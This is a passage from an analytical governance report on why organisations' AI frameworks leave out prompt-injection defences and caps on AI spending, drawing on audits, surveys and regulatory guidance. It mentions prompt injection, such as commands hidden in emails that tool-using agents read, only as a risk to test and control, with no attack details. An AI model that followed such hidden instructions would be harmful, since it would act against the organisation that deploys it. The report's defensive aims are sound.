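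The ATO's list of models gave each model's name, its group and when it ran, but left out its ongoing cost, as well as its purpose, data, performance and the results of any ethics or privacy review. ANAO suggests that every government body's AI inventory could include cost, but none of its seven recommendations to the ATO deals with spending.

In a June 2026 report on 27 of the largest federal bodies, ANAO made 86 findings, of which 61 concerned IT controls and 39 of those concerned security. Only one of the 22 bodies that must follow eight basic security measures reported full compliance, down from five the year before. The report's section on AI, by contrast, examines whether these bodies publish clear statements about how they use AI. These auditors raise security more often than any other subject, but they test it on financial systems, where they would look for a former employee's account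 that is still active rather than a command hidden in an email.

### The verdict on security

The complaint that security is missing is wrong about the texts. NIST's profile includes a specific action on prompt injection, which is first on OWASP's list, and American federal documents mention security more than any other risk. An organisation can copy a clause on security in an afternoon.

A narrower complaint is much better supported, namely that most organisations have no working defence against prompt injection and have never tested for it. The main evidence is IANS's survey, which found that 71% of organisations did no adversarial testing. The sample is small and the sponsor has an interest in the result, but 71% is too large a share for either problem to explain. The audits are consistent with this, although they contain little about prompt injection itself, and Ontario's did not examine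 it at all.

It is much less certain that security is handled worse than the other risks. In New South Wales the difference was two projects, among the security chiefs it was a few respondents, and at the ATO the checks on bias were missing in most cases. An auditor should therefore expect the framework to cover security on paper and concentrate on testing the controls. The auditor should be equally sceptical of the bias and hallucination columns of the coverage matrix.

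### The verdict on cost

The complaint that AI frameworks omit cost is mostly right. OWASP's list is a clear exception, but it is written for security specialists, and a finance director may never read it. The OCC's list for bank examiners has no component dedicated to spending.

There is little evidence on whether organisations lack the control itself. Spending rules are often in finance policies, and caps are in provider account settings, so a study of AI documents or an audit of AI governance might miss them. EY's 64% suggests that many companies have something in place, though perhaps only a budget and a monthly report. The New South Wales audit is the best evidence of a real gap because the auditors examined the agencies themselves, but they looked for central tracking and budgets and did not test a cap.

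## Why security and cost get left out

Security and cost need different explanations. Published frameworks usually cover security, but most organisations never test for prompt injection. Cost is often missing from the frameworks themselves. An explanation also has to show why these two failures are neglected more than hallucination, bias and data leakage, so a reason that applies equally to all five is not enough. It is not certain that security is neglected more than those three.

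Six premises could each be part of the answer.

| Premise | What it might explain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Frameworks grew from ethical principles and legal duties | Missing cost rules | Direct, from the texts |
| 2. Different departments write the framework, stop attacks and pay the bills | Both gaps | Direct on who owns what; plausible as a cause |
| 3. Regulators wrote model-risk rules for predictive models | Both gaps, at banks | Direct on what the rules cover; plausible as a cause |
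| 4. Standards require risk assessment without a method, and injection has no agreed pass mark | Untested injection defences | Direct on the standards; plausible as a cause |
| 5. Agents and usage pricing arrived after many frameworks | Both gaps | Direct for injection; weak for cost |
| 6. Organisations are ranking their risks sensibly | Both gaps | Mostly plausibility |

### Ethical principles and legal duties

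Many AI frameworks began as statements of what an organisation owes other people, such as fair treatment and privacy, whereas a runaway bill mainly hurts the organisation itself. Huwyler draws this distinction for the EU AI Act, which grades risks by their harm to society rather than by a company's own exposure. Similarly, none of the five principles behind the New South Wales assessment framework mentions spending.

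Even a framework designed to measure financial losses can leave out runaway costs. Huwyler designed a list of AI threats to help companies estimate the financial losses from them. It has nine groups of threats and five types of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. The list includes floods of hostile queries, but it has no obvious place for an agent that repeats a failing task all weekend or for the resulting bill.

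The premise is much weaker for security, because the law requires it. The EU AI Act covers attacks on high-risk systems, and data protection laws generally require companies to keep personal data secure. A lawyer who builds a framework from these duties will include security, though probably in general terms that don't mention specific attacks, such as a command hidden in an email.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), a survey of 300 IT and security professionals, offers some support for this narrower version. It concludes that many organisations treat AI security as an extension of their privacy and governance programmes. Data exposure was the top security concern for 52% of respondents, followed by regulatory compliance (16%), tampering with models (12%) and data poisoning (10%). If each respondent chose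 one answer, prompt injection and all other concerns together account for the remaining 10%.

However, the respondents worked in IT and security, so lawyers' habits can't be the only reason they ranked attacks on models so low. Some of the 52% may also have had prompt injection in mind, since it can expose data. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Legal duties don't easily explain why a public body's AI framework would leave out spending, because public bodies usually have duties about money. Ontario's auditors, for example, judged the province's choice of AI tools partly on economy. More likely, the duty is in the finance rules and the people who write the AI framework leave it there.

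A researcher could test the premise by collecting a hundred company frameworks and recording which published documents each one cites and whether it covers cost. Frameworks based on OWASP's list should cover cost far more often than those based on ethical principles or the EU AI Act.

### Split ownership

Privacy, legal and data staff often lead AI governance. According to the *AI Governance Profession Report* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, primary responsibility lies with privacy teams at 22% of organisations, legal and compliance at 22%, IT at 17% and data governance at 10%. IAPP (2025) also lists ten functions that have taken on, or will take on, additional responsibility for AI governance, and finance is not among them. The survey, which IAPP ran with the governance-software company Credo AI, reached more than 670 people in 45 countries, according to *Benchmarking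 AI Governance Practices and Challenges*.

AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* gives a much higher figure, reporting that 67% of companies give the privacy function primary responsibility. It also attributes its figure to IAPP research, so the gap between 22% and 67% probably comes from a difference in the question or the respondents. Both figures may be too high, because an association of privacy professionals is likely to reach organisations where privacy has a large role.

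The surveys differ on who protects the systems. Security teams lead at 53% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. But in a survey by Acuvity, a company that sells AI security, chief information officers led AI security at 29% of organisations and chief information security officers came fourth with 14.5%, Security Magazine reports. Both could be right if security teams do the work while a chief information officer above them is formally in charge.

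Who decides on deployment may matter more. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey that dedicated AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups all make these decisions, even where the security team is responsible for protection. At the retailer, the customer-service department could connect its assistant to the mailbox before anyone in security heard about it.

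The departments may also misunderstand each other. Huwyler describes a "language barrier" between security staff, who discuss technical attacks, and lawyers and board members, who want to know about fines and liability. This is believable, but Huwyler doesn't measure it.

In IAPP's list, however, 53% of organisations had given security staff additional responsibility for governance or planned to, only four percentage points below the figure for privacy. It is also normal to divide the work between policies. An AI policy doesn't need to repeat the retailer's rules on passwords or expenses, and a risk is not a gap if another policy controls it.

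Leaving a risk to another department's policy creates a gap when neither policy names that risk. Suppose a retailer's AI policy leaves spending to finance, and the finance policy requires managers to review their budgets each month. The finance staff wrote that rule with people placing orders in mind, not software that can spend money by itself all night. Each department can then tell the auditor in good faith that the other one handles runaway AI costs.

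In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) call a similar problem a "governance vacuum". IT, security, legal and procurement staff each have a formal mandate, but none of these mandates covers employees' everyday use of AI tools, so no unit is accountable for an incident. In their procurement example, government buyers ordinarily assess a supplier's price and stability, but not whether its model can withstand an attack.

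Salahuddin and colleagues built their argument from existing literature and have yet to test it with interviews or case studies. A direct test would compare organisations whose AI committee includes someone from security and someone from finance with similar organisations whose committee doesn't. If split ownership causes the gaps, the first group should more often have a tested prompt injection defence and a working spending cap. A single auditor could run a quicker check by asking each department who would stop an overspending agent at midnight and comparing the answers.

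### Banking rules for predictive models

Banks have managed the risk of faulty models for much longer than most companies. From 2011, American banks worked from the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance, which covered models such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. A bank that extended this process to chatbots might have missed hidden instructions, because a credit model takes fixed inputs such as income and debt and has no tools for an attacker to use. A credit model's running costs are also fairly steady, so nobody would have needed a spending cap.

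On 17 April 2026, federal regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers a credit score but not a chatbot's reply. The regulators also explicitly excluded generative AI and agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks need not follow the guidance even for the models it covers, since failure to comply won't lead to supervisory criticism.

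Some commentators took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators left these systems out because the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. The regulators promised to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

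*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of American banks published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI. The OCC followed on 4 November with its own examiner framework, aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. By then, national banks had gone more than six months without federal model-risk guidance that covered their chatbots, although other rules on security and suppliers still applied.

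The OCC's framework corrects much of the problem for security. It suggests grading a system by what could go wrong and how freely it acts, rather than how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface (everything an attacker could exploit). The law firm also notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

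The banking history has two weaknesses as a general explanation. Most retailers and government agencies never used SR 11-7, yet they seem to have the same gaps. Rules for predictive models would also have left out hallucination, because models such as those used for credit don't fabricate information. The explanation could still be right about banks. If it is, banks should be further behind on injection tests and spending caps than similar-sized companies in other industries, and should catch up as examiners begin to use the new material.

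### No method and no pass mark

Huwyler writes that the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 "mandate that risk be assessed but do not prescribe how". For instance, clause 6.1 of the ISO standard requires a risk assessment but leaves the method to the organisation. Huwyler is promoting a method for these assessments, but the description matches the texts. An organisation can satisfy such a clause by rating prompt injection "medium" on a coloured chart without testing whether an attack would work.

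Management also has to choose its own limits for hallucination and bias. New York City's law on hiring tools sets no minimum ratio, yet employers still produced bias audits. The lack of a pass mark can therefore explain why prompt injection gets left out only if it is a bigger obstacle for injection than for the other failures.

A hallucination rate from a random sample describes what ordinary customers receive, but a prompt injection rate depends on who is attacking and how often they try. A security chief therefore can't easily tell whether a 1% injection rate is good or disastrous. NIST's generative AI profile recommends red teaming for injection, but without an agreed standard for judging the results, the test's owner may not be able to decide what to do about them.

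The retailer can get around this by setting the pass mark on actions instead of the model's replies. "No payment above £50 without approval" and a daily limit on total refunds are both clear standards, however many attacks the testers try. The lack of an industry pass mark may explain why organisations put off testing, but it doesn't justify the delay. It can't explain why they leave out cost, because an approved budget is already a pass mark.

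In IANS's survey of security chiefs, 37% of organisations did not consider adversarial testing a priority. This also counts against the premise, because a better method wouldn't by itself change their priorities. To find out how much method matters, a large organisation could tell all its departments to test for prompt injection, give half of them ready-made attacks and a pass mark, and count how many in each half finish within three months.

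### Frameworks older than the risks

An employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, but a government rule takes months or years. Salahuddin and colleagues call this "speed asymmetry". They cite the UK Cabinet Office, which warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive data into generative AI tools that many of them were already using.

Outdated guidance is a plausible reason for a policy to leave out prompt injection. NIST left the attack out of its main framework in January 2023 and added it in the generative AI profile of July 2024, so a company that wrote its policy from the 2023 text and never revised it would have omitted the attack unintentionally.

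Timing explains the omission of cost less well. NIST's profile contains no control on an organisation's own AI spending, although developers were already paying for models by the token in 2024. The OCC wrote its examiner framework in late 2026, after agents and usage pricing had spread, but still included no separate component for spending. It told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so it may have left out that component because it expects banks to control AI spending under their existing rules.

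Timing is a more convincing explanation for the gaps in companies' own frameworks. The imaginary insurer, for example, approved its coding agent at a fixed price and did not review it when the supplier switched to usage pricing. Comparing old and new versions of the same company's framework would show how much of the gap is due to the framework's age. If timing is the main cause, revisions from 2026 would probably add both injection tests and spending caps, but if something else keeps cost out, they would probably add only injection tests.

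### Whether organisations are ranking risks sensibly

Security and cost may get left out because nothing has gone wrong. Microsoft reported that the EchoLeak flaw affected no customers, many other injection reports describe researchers' demonstrations, and Amazon's $1.8 million overrun is trivial for Amazon. A company with limited staff could reasonably deal first with the wrong answers its customers receive every day. Unreliable output accounted for 36 (27%) of the 133 incidents that Huwyler reviewed, though the larger "misuse" group includes an unknown number of injections.

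Whether this ranking is sensible depends on the chance of a successful injection, which nobody knows. Suppose one would cost the retailer £500,000, and spending £10,000 a year on testing and tighter permissions would halve the chance of it. The spending pays for itself if the annual chance without it is above 4%, because 0.04 × £500,000 × 0.5 = £10,000. At 1%, the retailer is right to wait, but at 10%, waiting costs it an expected net £15,000 a year.

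A spending cap is much easier to justify than elaborate defences against prompt injection. If setting one takes £200 of an engineer's time and would prevent a £10,000 overrun, it is worth doing whenever the chance of such an overrun is above 2%. A team that ranks risks sensibly might therefore delay building the injection defences, but it would rarely have a good reason to run an agent without a cap.

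The small number of confirmed losses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an organisation that keeps no logs of prompts and tool use would probably never find out about a successful injection. Huwyler similarly suspects that public incident records undercount bias because companies don't disclose their internal failures.

#### What executives and practitioners believe

Executives usually set priorities, so it matters whether they know the state of the controls. Heimdal (2026), a security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in Britain and the United States. Among American executives and vice presidents, 29% said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who manage it. In Britain the figures were 18% and 11%.

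The SANS Institute, which sells security training, found a similar difference. Half of the senior security executives it surveyed reported a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*. SANS surveyed 536 practitioners but only 57 executives, so the gap is barely statistically significant. The two groups may also work for different organisations.

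Neither survey shows who is right. Practitioners see more of the faults, but they may exaggerate them to get a bigger budget, and both sponsors benefit from alarm. In Heimdal's results, 71% of American executives did not say that AI risk was under control, so false confidence among executives can explain only part of the neglect.

Teams that know more about their organisation's AI use seem to worry more about data leakage. Among British teams that could see all of that use, 56% called data leakage a top concern, compared with 27% of teams that could see none of it, according to a Heimdal press release carried by TechRound. Seeing the problem may have worried them, or worried teams may have installed more monitoring. If seeing the problem caused the worry, organisations with poor visibility are ranking their risks on bad information.

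An auditor can check the risk register to see whether prompt injection was left out deliberately or by oversight. If someone weighed the risk sensibly, the register will have an entry with an estimated loss, a rough likelihood, the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date. If there is no entry, nobody ranked the risk, and the argument that there have been few confirmed losses is an excuse made afterwards.

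### The remedy for each cause

| If the cause is | The organisation should |
|---|---|
| Ethical and legal origins | Add harm to the organisation itself, including overspending, to the risks that every AI approval must consider |
| Split ownership | Name one owner for each failure in each system, and link the AI, security and finance policies to each other |
| Old model-risk rules | Decide which systems need controls by what they can do, whether or not they meet the definition of a model |
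| No method or pass mark | Set pass marks on actions, such as payments and data transfers, before testing |
| Outdated frameworks | Repeat the approval when a system gains a tool, changes its model or moves to usage pricing |
| A deliberate ranking | Record the estimate, the person who accepted the risk and the date on which the acceptance expires |

A named owner and linked policies are the best place to start. They cost almost nothing, and they would help even if the gaps were really caused by the framework's age or legal origins, because someone would then have a reason to notice what is missing.

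The links have to be specific. For example, the retailer's AI policy could state that section 4 of the finance policy sets a daily cap for every AI system, and that the head of engineering maintains the caps. If it said only "See the finance policy", readers would still have to search that document. The finance policy should refer back to the AI policy.

Owners also need enough authority to act. A security manager who is responsible for prompt injection, but has no power to delay a launch, can only record an objection. The head of engineering can set a spending cap alone, but should need someone else's approval to remove it.
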